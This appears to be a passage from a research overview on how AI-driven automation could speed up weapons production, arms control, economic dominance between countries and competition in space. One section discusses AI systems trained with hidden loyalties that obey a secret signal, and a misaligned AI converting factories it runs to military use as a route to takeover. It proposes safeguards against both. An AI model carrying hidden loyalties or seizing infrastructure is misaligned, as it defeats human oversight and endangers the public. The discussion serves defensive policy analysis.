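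The recent cases are slower, except for Ukraine's drone production. Ukraine began making FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small drones that pilots steer by watching a camera feed, in small workshops. It made roughly 2 million drones in 2024. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky was claiming an output of 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). If Zelensky is right, Ukrainian production has doubled about every ten months, far faster than the worldwide rate in the table.

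Artillery shell production shows how badly conversion can go. The US Army wanted to raise output from about 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Five months after that deadline, it could make only 36,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which is growth of about 27 percent a year. Europe has done better. UNITED24 Media's *Europe's Artillery Production Skyrockets* projects that European output could reach 2.4 million shells in 2026, eight times the level four years earlier.

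### What slowed them

Automation would help with some of the causes of delay much more than with others.

| Cause of delay | Where it mattered most | Would automation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trained workers | The United States by 1944 | Almost entirely |
| Too few machine tools | American tanks and aircraft | Mostly, once machinery output had grown |
| Constant design changes | American tanks and bombers | Mostly |
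| Explosives and special materials | Shells, rubber | Only if someone built the plants in advance |
| Lack of authority to convert factories | American car plants before 1942 | No |

By 1944, labour was the only resource still in seriously short supply in the United States. The War Production Board describes the problem as many separate shortages of particular skills in particular plants and towns. Robots that could learn any job and work anywhere would solve this. They would only have eased the Soviet Union's problem in 1941, when it moved much of its tank industry east to escape the German advance and plants could make few tanks while their machinery was in transit.

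Carmakers could not simply switch to making tanks, mainly because they needed new tooling. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to start making one model of tank, and Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools for aircraft engines. About 200 small firms made most of the country's machine tools, and customers waited six to twelve months for delivery. Tanks also needed stronger buildings and a different layout, and two huge plants that the government built for tanks made 40 percent of them. In October 1941, carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their war work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones.

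A fast-growing automated economy would make far more machinery than today's, so this shortage would probably be brief. Such an economy also might not need to convert many civilian production lines. Drexler's factory of single-motion devices would be very hard to switch to another product, but the robots and machine tools that built it could build an arms factory next. The industries that make machines are therefore a better guide to a country's military potential than its consumer goods factories.

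Design changes were expensive because people had to do the redesign and retooling. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the B-24 bomber took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. AI systems could do most of the engineering in parallel. If robots worked at human speed around the clock, 1,000 of them could do the retooling in about 12 days.

Pressure can also make factories more productive. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* found that productivity in American aircraft plants during World War II rose most where capacity was tightest. Estimates of a country's wartime production based on its peacetime output per factory could therefore be too low. The effect might be weaker in automated factories, though, because AI managers would have looked for the same improvements in peacetime.

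Explosives are harder to improvise. In July 1940 the entire American munitions industry could make only 12 tons of TNT and 30 tons of smokeless powder a day, according to CSBA's *Arsenal of Democracy*. A single wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons of TNT a day. The United States then let the industry decline again. The Defense Post reports that to expand production recently, the army has had to reopen run-down lines and find new suppliers of TNT, which no American plant had made since the 1980s. The current bottleneck in American shell production, however, is a shortage of forged metal bodies, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026), which cites a Pentagon watchdog. Robots could forge metal and build chemical plants, but a country would still have to start building the plants well before it needed them.

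Automation would do least to reduce the need for government authority to make companies convert their factories. When the United States began to rearm in earnest in mid-1940, carmakers were enjoying a recovery in sales and said that little of their factory space could make weapons. Estimates of the convertible share ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the industry's own were near the bottom. Carmakers changed their minds only after the government restricted car production. The government did not stop car production until early 1942, and by July of that year 95 percent of the industry was doing war work.

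A large enough automated economy could avoid this conflict, because it could rearm without taking anything from consumers. After its output doubled three times, a country could spend 5 percent of that output on weapons and produce arms equal to two-fifths of everything it makes today. That is close to the share of output the United States devoted to the war in 1944, when it had to ration tyres and ban new cars.

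### How long an arsenal would take

The time needed to build a stock of weapons is the conversion delay plus the time that the converted factories need to produce it. If *d* is the delay in months, *S* the desired stock and *m* the converted output per month, the total is

*t* = *d* + *S* / *m*.

Suppose one country had all the factories that made the world's 16 million drones in 2025, and could switch a quarter of that capacity to military models after three months. It would then make about 333,000 military drones a month, so building a stock of 2 million would take nine months, including the initial three. The table shows what happens as capacity doubles.

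| Doublings of capacity | Months to 2 million, three-month delay | Months to 2 million, one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

After two doublings, the three-month delay accounts for two-thirds of the total time. Adding more factories could then save at most a month and a half, while cutting the delay to one month would save two. An industrial explosion would therefore make preparation matter more than the number of factories. A country that kept designs, spare tooling and trained AI systems ready could be much more dangerous than a larger one that did not.

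The drones would also need explosives, about 2,000 tonnes for 2 million drones carrying a kilogram each. Producing that much TNT would have taken six months at the American rate of July 1940, but the West Virginia plant could have done it in under three weeks. A country with drone factories but no explosives industry could easily take longer to make the explosives than the drones.

General-purpose robots could be ready much sooner, because they would already exist. In a country with 20 million of them, converting 5 percent would provide a million, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. Most would not need weapons, because armies employ many people to drive, cook, repair vehicles and move supplies, and robots that do this work would free soldiers to fight. A rival watching for armed robots could miss this kind of mobilisation.

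Some governments are trying to shorten the delay. In 2025 a US House committee proposed spending $131 million on a reserve of commercial factories that could switch to military production. Wanek supports the idea but considers the budget far too small. He also doubts that converted lines could make the most advanced weapons, and suggests trucks, small-calibre ammunition and commercial drones instead. These are largely the goods an automated civilian economy would already make in the greatest numbers.

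### What treaties could still limit

Arms treaties have usually counted weapons, which works well when the weapons take years to replace. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. These took about three years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so a count of them was a fair guide to naval strength for several years.

Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100,000 armed drones each. After two doublings of capacity, the drone-making country in the example could produce 1.3 million a month once it had converted its factories. The conversion would take three months, and the country would then reach the limit in two or three days. The treaty would still be useful because it would give the other side about three months' warning, but almost all of that would come from the conversion delay.

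A better treaty might try to lengthen the delay by banning stores of military tooling, limiting explosives plants and requiring countries to keep warheads far from drones. In the same example, halving the number of factories would add only a month and a half, whereas lengthening the delay from three months to nine would add six months. Countries would also give up less civilian production, which should make such limits easier to accept. But programmes like the proposed American reserve would shorten the delay.

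Inspectors would have to watch civilian factories as well as arsenals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors already visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals with possible military uses. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors stationed at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk checked what came out. The Treaty of Versailles is less encouraging. It required Germany to make arms only in factories the Allies had approved, but Germany developed weapons abroad and built civilian aircraft that could serve as bombers.

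Software would be the hardest thing to inspect. Two governments could have physically identical robots even if only one had military software ready to install. Inspectors might confirm what a robot was running that day, but they could not rule out other software stored elsewhere. They would probably learn more from things that are slow to change or hard to hide, such as explosives plants, ammunition stores and large military exercises.

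### Rules on civilian robots and drones

Most current rules govern who may buy the hardware or how armed forces may use it. None of the main ones limits how much convertible industry a country may have.

| Place | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023 | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't ban autonomous weapons |
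| United States | Purchasing law of 2023 and communications rules of December 2025 | Restrict federal purchases of Chinese drones and block approval of most new foreign models |
| China | Drone export controls from 2023, revised in 2024 | Require licences for some drones and parts, and ban exports that the seller knows are for military use |
| European Union | Dual-use regulation of 2021 | Requires licences for listed goods, and for some unlisted ones with military uses in embargoed countries |
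| European Union | AI Act of 2024 | Exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

Export controls work best on goods that few civilians want. Drones have millions of civilian buyers, and if armies had received just 2 percent of the 16 million made in 2025, they would have had 320,000 more. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, mainly lists drones that can fly for an hour or more, so many cheap models fall outside it. China's ban on exporting drones for military use depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans, and both sides in Ukraine have relied heavily on Chinese parts. General-purpose robots would be even harder to control, because the same model could work in a warehouse or a military supply depot.

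Some robot makers have tried to limit military use themselves. In 2022 six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers brought a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise with Cambodia. Observers have identified robots in other Chinese military footage as Unitree models, although Unitree says it does not sell to armies. In 2025 American lawmakers asked their government to investigate the company. Foundation, an American company started after the pledge, openly develops its humanoid for military work. The pledge also doesn't bind buyers, and Denain and Rivière note that four-legged models now start at about $1,600.

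The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons focus on machines that select and attack targets without human control, so even a strict treaty on such weapons would leave a country free to build as many drone factories and supply robots as it liked. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to propose elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further consultations, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

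### Who would give the orders

One software update might be enough to convert a fleet of civilian robots to military use, whereas converting a car plant in 1942 took the cooperation of managers, engineers and thousands of workers. Whoever could send that update would hold enormous power, and it might not be the robots' owner. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over several Unitree robot models, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby.

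The order would most likely come from a government. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson describes how a head of state might demand a robot army that obeyed him personally. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the American constitution but is not sure that it would be illegal, since nobody wrote the law with robot soldiers in mind. He expects the danger to rise sharply once machines can fully replace soldiers, because a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

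A small group could also seize power with only part of the armed forces. According to *AI-enabled coups*, past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Dividing a million robots among ten independent commands would leave 100,000 in each, far more than most plotters have had. The division would still help because the other nine commands could resist, but only if the commands didn't all run software with the same flaw or hidden loyalty.

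Hidden loyalties are the main worry about companies. A developer, or a few of its employees, could train an AI system to behave normally until it received a signal and then obey them. If that system ran both the factories and the army, they could use military force without persuading any generals. An honest company would have a milder form of this power, since it could withhold updates during a war it opposed. Governments may try to avoid this by taking control of the software themselves, but a head of state could then misuse it more easily.

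A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might already control the factories it needed, because people had built them and put it in charge for ordinary commercial reasons. It could convert them to military use by changing the production plan, which it might have the authority to do. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover possible sooner.

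Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 percent, compared with perhaps 2 percent for a coup without AI. These are personal judgements that no past case could confirm. He suggests that military AI should follow the law rather than any individual and report suspicious orders to several people. He also wants one team of experts to try to plant hidden loyalties in test systems while another team tries to find them. Governments could add safeguards that do not depend on the AI, such as requiring several officials to approve a conversion to military use and storing weapons separately from robots.

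All of these measures would slow an army's response, which is partly their purpose. A government that feared a surprise attack would be tempted to remove them, and could do so secretly if nobody outside the armed forces had the right to check. Davidson hopes that armed forces will agree on principles for buying AI before robots can replace soldiers. Agreement would be easier while the officers who would have to insist on those principles still had some power.

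### Reasons the danger may be smaller

Consumer hardware is fragile, but low reliability matters less when a weapon is cheap and factories can replace it quickly. Cheap drones struggle in bad weather and against jamming, and the British defence institute RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. But it also estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment. Fragility is a stronger objection to using humanoids, which cost far more and have no comparable record in combat. Most humanoids also run for only a few hours on a battery.

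Shortages of special materials or parts could also hold back a country with plenty of factories. China makes about 90% of the strongest rare-earth magnets, which drone motors use. Wanek reports that the US Navy has been short of rocket motors and electronic parts for its missiles. Even in 1944, American factories still needed some natural rubber to make large tyres, and the national stockpile had fallen from 633,000 tons to 96,000. Stockpiles and substitutes can overcome such shortages, but preparing them takes time, and foreign governments may notice the preparations.

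Nuclear deterrence is a more serious objection. A country with a hundred times as many drones as its rival would still hesitate to invade if the rival could destroy its cities. Its lead in conventional weapons would then be much less useful than one would expect from the production figures. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they have not prevented wars too limited to provoke their use.

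Large numbers of cheap machines might also weaken nuclear deterrence. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and used them to attack air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Missile submarines are much harder to find, so most nuclear powers would probably keep the ability to retaliate for a long time. A government that began to doubt this ability might threaten to use its nuclear weapons while its rival was still converting factories to military use.

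## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could grow its way to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson is interested in whether growth alone would be enough, without breaking international norms, since a country that produced nearly everything in the world would have little need to attack anyone. He thinks it probably would be, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the country's technology from spreading. He calls the essay speculative and tentative.

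### Why a larger economy might grow faster

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. An economy eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size a century later. That ratio rises only if the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one.

Davidson expects growth to speed up after AGI, because an economy could turn its output into more workers as well as more machines. He illustrates this with the formula

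*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *Y*(*t*) is its size after *t* years and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the current size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries start at 60 and 40, *k* is 0.001, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
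|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 percent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |

By year 15, one country's annual growth rate has risen from 6 to 60 percent and the other's from 4 to 10 percent. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a limited period.

Binder's growth calculations contain no such acceleration, because they hold technology fixed. Size speeds growth only if factories get better at making factories as they multiply. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how costs fall in other industries as production rises, and estimated that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If robots improved like the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double after three doublings in the number of robots.

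The formula assumes that a country's industrial growth rate doubles each time its industry doubles in size. If it took three doublings in size to double the growth rate, the larger country would have to grow 180-fold to reach an 86 percent share, compared with tenfold in the table. World industry would then be about 126 times its present size. If energy use had grown in proportion, the added heat would equal almost 2 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so environmental limits might constrain growth before size alone decided the outcome.

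A head start could matter before size does, because a country that starts first gains a lead even if its growth rate stays constant. But the lead stops widening in relative terms once its rivals grow as fast.

### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters trade freely among themselves, they act as one larger economy and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

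Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of the world economy rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the United States increased its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73 percent. If China did the same, its share would be two-thirds. Britain's rise is a weak basis for a forecast, because it took four centuries and Britain had an empire.

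An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia could start with a majority of world output, about 50.5 percent by Davidson's figures. Losing even Australia, which produces 1.5 percent, would end that majority.

A bigger difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace it. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and he expects it to recover quickly if its economy doubles every few weeks. At one doubling a year, recovery would take about 19 months.

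The losses might also be unequal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would drop to 43 percent. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a deal in which the leader keeps trading on terms that preserve its lead. Either would give other countries time to prepare.

Excluding the rest of the world would also set a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same. Seven rounds would leave two people. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first round.

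He replies that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold an alliance together. This reply is more convincing for a single country than for an alliance. Australia's vote would be decisive while the alliance held 50.5 percent of world output, but would not matter once the alliance held 90 percent, so a small ally should insist on guarantees before joining.

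### How technology could spread

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy improvements that the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The larger country in the table pulls away only because the smaller one has to make every advance by itself.

AI companies have already struggled to keep secrets. Davidson points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, itself made similar systems easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods. Robots would be even harder to protect, because a rival could buy one and take it apart.

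A government would also have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. When an American firm sells advanced robots to a German one, both firms gain, but other German companies also learn how to make such robots. The American firm has no reason to consider this, even though it reduces America's future share of the world economy. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, so a government can act fast. But controlling one AI model is much easier than controlling every robot, chip and machine tool a country sells.

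Most of the new factories might not be in the country that leads in AI. About three-quarters of the world economy is outside the United States, including most of the workers, machines and raw materials that American AI would need. Davidson expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad. Their AI might, for example, direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. If the US government banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

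Even if the factories were in Germany, an AI company with no rivals could take most of the profit or buy them. But Germany could tax the factories and would have the technology within its borders.

Davidson sees two situations in which a leader might block diffusion anyway. A small group that had seized power might want to dominate the world and could use obedient AI to enforce its trade bans. He thinks it is more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

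A larger economy does not always bring a matching technological lead. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought discussion between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the idea that a country whose economy is twice the size of its rival's could have a technological lead of 30 years, about how long economies have recently taken to double. By this reasoning, the United States would be almost 150 years ahead of Switzerland, because its economy is about 30 times as large, but the two countries use much the same technology.

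However, catching up could become harder after AGI. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Philip Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up. They attract investment partly because they have many workers and few machines, so each new machine can earn a lot. If robots can work anywhere, that advantage disappears. A country might then have access to the best designs but too little capital to use them.

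### How large a lead would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thinks Davidson overestimates how much technology would spread between countries. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems did the research and no human employees knew the secrets. He argues that a six-month lead could be enough for China, or perhaps even Israel, to outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

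Davidson replies that other countries would have AI too, and that copying should speed up along with invention because imitators start with more clues than inventors. But he accepts that a rival six months behind during an intelligence explosion might have far worse AI, and that the United States could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world in that case. He still doubts whether factories could multiply fast enough before other countries caught up.

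To estimate roughly how fast one country's economy would have to double to outgrow the rest of the world, suppose the entire economy starts doubling immediately while the rest of the world does not grow for six months.

| Country | Share of world output | Doublings needed to match the rest | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 percent | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| China | 20 percent | 2 | 3 months |
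| Israel | about 0.5 percent | 7.6 | 24 days |

At one doubling a year, a six-month lead would make an economy only 1.4 times as large. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would need a lead of about 19 months, or longer if its first doubling took several years, as Binder estimates. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on technology much faster than today's, such as tiny self-copying machines. He puts the chance that AI could develop them within about three months above 5 percent but below 50 percent. If industry doubles yearly, a country that takes a year to copy a rival's robot falls only one doubling behind, so Davidson's position fits the current growth estimates better.

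Theft could also shorten the lead before AI takes over the research. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considers it highly plausible that China will steal a leading American company's AI model.

By the same reasoning, Davidson estimates that if a company with a monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion of factories and equipment, it would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. He would bet against this but does not rule it out.

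Nuclear deterrence would limit the value of both economic dominance and a large arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Davidson answered that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons.

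### Losing the race to AGI but leading in industry

China could reach AGI after the United States and still lead an industrial explosion, because it already makes more of the goods needed for one. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The last column of the table shows how long the United States would take to catch up if its output doubled every year while China's stayed the same.

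| Measure | China | United States | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | about 28 percent | about 17 percent | 0.7 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 10,100 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 1.2 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 | 3.1 |
| Steel produced, 2024 | 1,005 million tonnes | 79 million tonnes | 3.7 |

A one-year lead in AGI would overcome China's advantage in total manufacturing but not in robots or steel. Robots and steel may be the better guide, since fast growth depends on them. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder also said he expected China's self-reproduction rate to be somewhat higher than America's because its industry uses more labour, though he found no reliable Chinese data. A small difference would take a while to matter. If China grew at a rate of 0.8 and the United States at 0.7, China would need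 about seven years to close a twofold American lead.

Authoritarian governments might have other advantages, since they can override local opposition to factories and hold down consumption to pay for investment. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. At a self-reproduction rate of 0.8, a country that reinvested 80 percent of its output would catch up in about three years with one that started twice as large but reinvested half.

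However, the record of autocracies shows little sign of a general advantage. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* describes research that found no clear evidence that autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, but did find slower growth where one person holds power. Such a ruler might be able to order a huge building programme, but officials might be afraid to report that it was failing.

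High investment can also produce the wrong things. At the Aspen Security Forum panel *Out of This World*, one speaker asked whether China's rocket and satellite industry, with its enormous new factories, would turn out like the country's electric vehicle industry or its real estate bust. Democracies can also invest heavily when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War.

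China's clearest weakness is its limited supply of computer chips. The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an interview with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, covers both this weakness and China's advantages in energy and in putting AI to use. American and allied chip controls could slow Chinese industry even if China had all the steel it needed. Chan thinks it is hard to call the competition a race, because the United States and China want different things from AI. A country that cared more about using AI in factories than about building AGI first might be well prepared for an industrial explosion.

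### Whether countries could agree to hold back

Binder doubts that governments could avoid this competition even if they wanted to. If the United States and China both gave up automated factories, they would still have to stop every other country from building them, and Binder thinks "someone would say yes" because the temptation would never fade.

Limiting industrial growth is a collective-action problem, in which all countries would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by growing faster than the others. Suppose two countries with equal industry agree to double it only every three years, but one secretly doubles its industry every year. After five years, that country would have 91 percent of their combined industry.

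But a cheater would need years to get that far ahead, and the other countries could respond in that time. Suppose 20 countries with equal industries make the same agreement and one breaks it. The cheater would need more than six years to match the other 19 combined. After one year, its share would have risen only from 5 percent to about 8, and if the others noticed then, they could start growing at full speed too. Binder's argument is therefore strongest against restraint by one country, or restraint that continues whatever others do. An agreement that lets everyone resume growth when someone cheats would be harder to exploit.

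The oil cartel OPEC shows how such a threat can work and how it can hurt the country that carries it out. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia cut its oil production by about two-thirds to support prices while other members exceeded their quotas. It gave up in 1985 and raised output, and prices roughly halved the next year. Cheating was no longer profitable, but Saudi Arabia lost income too. Countries that resumed an industrial race would also hurt themselves, because they would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid.

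A uniform limit on growth would also be unfair, because it would fix each country's share of world industry at its present level. India or Nigeria would have little reason to accept that. Poorer countries would need permission to grow faster, or a share of the richer countries' output. Either would make the limits more complicated to enforce.

### What inspectors could count

The number of robots is a poor basis for an agreement, because there is no accepted count of humanoids and companies could switch to simpler machines. A limit on total electricity use or new factory capacity would be harder to avoid, because every kind of automated industry needs both. An electricity limit would have to cover off-grid solar panels.

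Factories are easy to see from space, but inspectors would also need to know what went on inside them. A large plant that used more power every month while its car park stayed empty would probably be automated. A company could hide automation for longer by refitting an existing factory, since the building would look the same. Inspectors would then have to watch deliveries of equipment or visit the site.

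Parts could help with both warning and enforcement. By Epoch's figures, a country that made ten million humanoids a year would need 60 million planetary gearboxes, 20 times current world production. A sudden rise in gearbox orders would be a clear warning, but an export ban would not work for long because many countries could learn to make gearboxes. Advanced chips are better suited to enforcement because few companies can make them or the machines that print them.

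Counting chips would still give only a vague idea of how many robots a country could run. By Binder's estimate of computing needs, 20 million robots would require more than five million chips. But if that estimate were wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the same chips could run 200,000 robots or two billion.

Penalties would have to come quickly. If a cheater doubled its industry every year while the others doubled theirs every three years, a one-year delay would multiply its size relative to theirs by 1.6. If it doubled every three months, its relative size would grow almost 13-fold. Members could agree in advance that a violation would automatically cut off the cheater's supply of chips and spare parts, and that the others could resume full growth as a last resort. Cutting off supplies would work best in the early years, before the cheater could make everything itself.

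Limits on industry should still be easier to verify than limits on software. The podcast Clearer Thinking mentions chip tracking, inspections and limits on training as ways to slow AI development. These methods mostly involve monitoring hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. A steel mill takes months to build and gives off heat that satellites can detect. However, a country could obey the limits on factories while secretly improving the AI and designs it would use if the agreement collapsed. The limits would also become harder to verify as factories became smaller and quicker to build.

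### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than all of today's industry uses. Davidson is unsure whether this would make an unequal world more unequal. If a country with 60 percent of the world economy took 60 percent of the resources in space, its share would stay the same. But taking resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, growth on Earth would eventually stop and poorer countries could catch up, whereas a country that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead might stay ahead forever.

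*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that moving first would bring a larger share. Its example is a "Dyson swarm", a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built by machines that mine asteroids and use the collectors' power to make more. The collecting area grows 80-fold in four years, so a rival who started then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Someone could also place collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. In a comment, Davidson asked whether most of this advantage was particular to space or just the result of accelerating growth, which might already have decided the winner on Earth. The 80-fold figure comes mostly from compound growth, but the shading advantage is particular to space.

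The United States has a large lead in space launch. According to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, SpaceX conducts five of every six American launches. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket was in service, and whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. But China is building large rocket factories and new launch sites, and CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* mentions China's progress in recovering used boosters. An American lead in launches might also matter much less once factories in space could build more factories from asteroids.

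The main space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bars countries from claiming the Moon, asteroids or any other part of space as their territory, including "by means of use or occupation". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The Space Review notes that the treaty reflected a time when states ran everything in space. The treaty does not mention mining or limit how much sunlight anyone may collect, and it allows conventional weapons in orbit. A country can leave with a year's notice, which could be the time its industry takes to double once.

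Some governments have filled the gaps in their own favour. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they mine from asteroids. The American-led Artemis Accords state that mining does not in itself amount to claiming territory, and more than 50 countries have signed them, though not China or Russia. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* goes too far in concluding that seizing power with a Dyson swarm would be completely legal, since filling the best orbits might count as appropriation by use, and the treaty requires countries to respect each other's interests. But no court has decided how these rules apply to sunlight.

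Daily Journal's *Space Race 2.0* describes how countries now compete to define the terms of the Outer Space Treaty before practice settles their meaning. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the institutions set up during the Cold War are no longer effective. A new treaty would be easiest to negotiate before anyone had much industry in space to protect, though the country with most of the rockets would have the least reason to sign.

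Regulators are already dealing with much smaller versions of the same problem. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. About 14,000 satellites were working in orbit at the time. If each of the million generated 100 kilowatts, their combined output would equal about half a percent of the energy people use today. Semafor doubts whether such data centres will work at all.

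In the United States, the FCC licenses satellites and regulates their debris, while the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, as *Space governance problem profile* explains. Their reviews cover matters such as radio interference and safety, but not how much of the best orbits one company or country should control. A United Nations agency coordinates radio frequencies between countries and generally gives priority to whoever files first. In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites. Under the agency's rules, an operator has nine years from filing to launch the first tenth of a large constellation. A country whose industry doubled every year could therefore reserve its place now and double its industry nine times before it had to have 20,000 satellites in orbit.

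## Whether any institution is preparing

The main published policies on robots in the United States, China and the European Union are meant to win more of the robot industry, keep out foreign machines or stop robots from injuring people. None of these policies prepares a government for an economy that doubles every year. The closest work to such preparation comes from about a dozen researchers, most of whom also work on other subjects.

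Preparation has five steps that an outsider can check.

| Step | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Regular figures on the human labour that goes into a new factory | Counts of robots sold |
| Analysing | An official study of what yearly doublings would do to taxes, permits or security | A forecast of robotics jobs or exports |
| Legal authority | A power to slow factory building, limit it or take a share in it | A power to subsidise factories or tax imports |
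| Planning | A document that names who would do what, and when | A strategy for leading the world in robotics |
| Practising | An exercise in which officials try out the plan | A conference with robot makers |

Promoting robotics does not count. It may even make preparation harder, since each subsidised factory adds an owner who would oppose later limits.

Practice is a separate step because plans that look complete often fail. In 1978 the US government ran Nifty Nugget, a three-week exercise in which officials pretended to mobilise for a sudden war in Europe. The transport agencies turned out to have conflicting plans, and the Pentagon set up a joint agency the next year to fix this.

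Governments can take the steps in any order. The table lists the closest thing to preparation that each body has made public, though armed forces in particular may have done more in secret.

| Body | Closest thing to preparation | Step it partly covers |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Powers to block or tax foreign robots | Legal authority, over imports |
| China | Past limits on new steel mills | Legal authority, over one industry |
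| European Union | Safety rules for machines that learn | Legal authority, over each product |
| Economic forecasters | Estimates of AI's effect on growth | Analysing, at near-ordinary growth rates |
| Defence ministries | Plans and exercises for wartime production | Planning and practising, for a different emergency |
| AI companies | Papers on jobs, taxes and slower AI training | Analysing, of neighbouring problems |
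| Forethought, Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving staff | Models of industrial growth | Analysing |

### The United States

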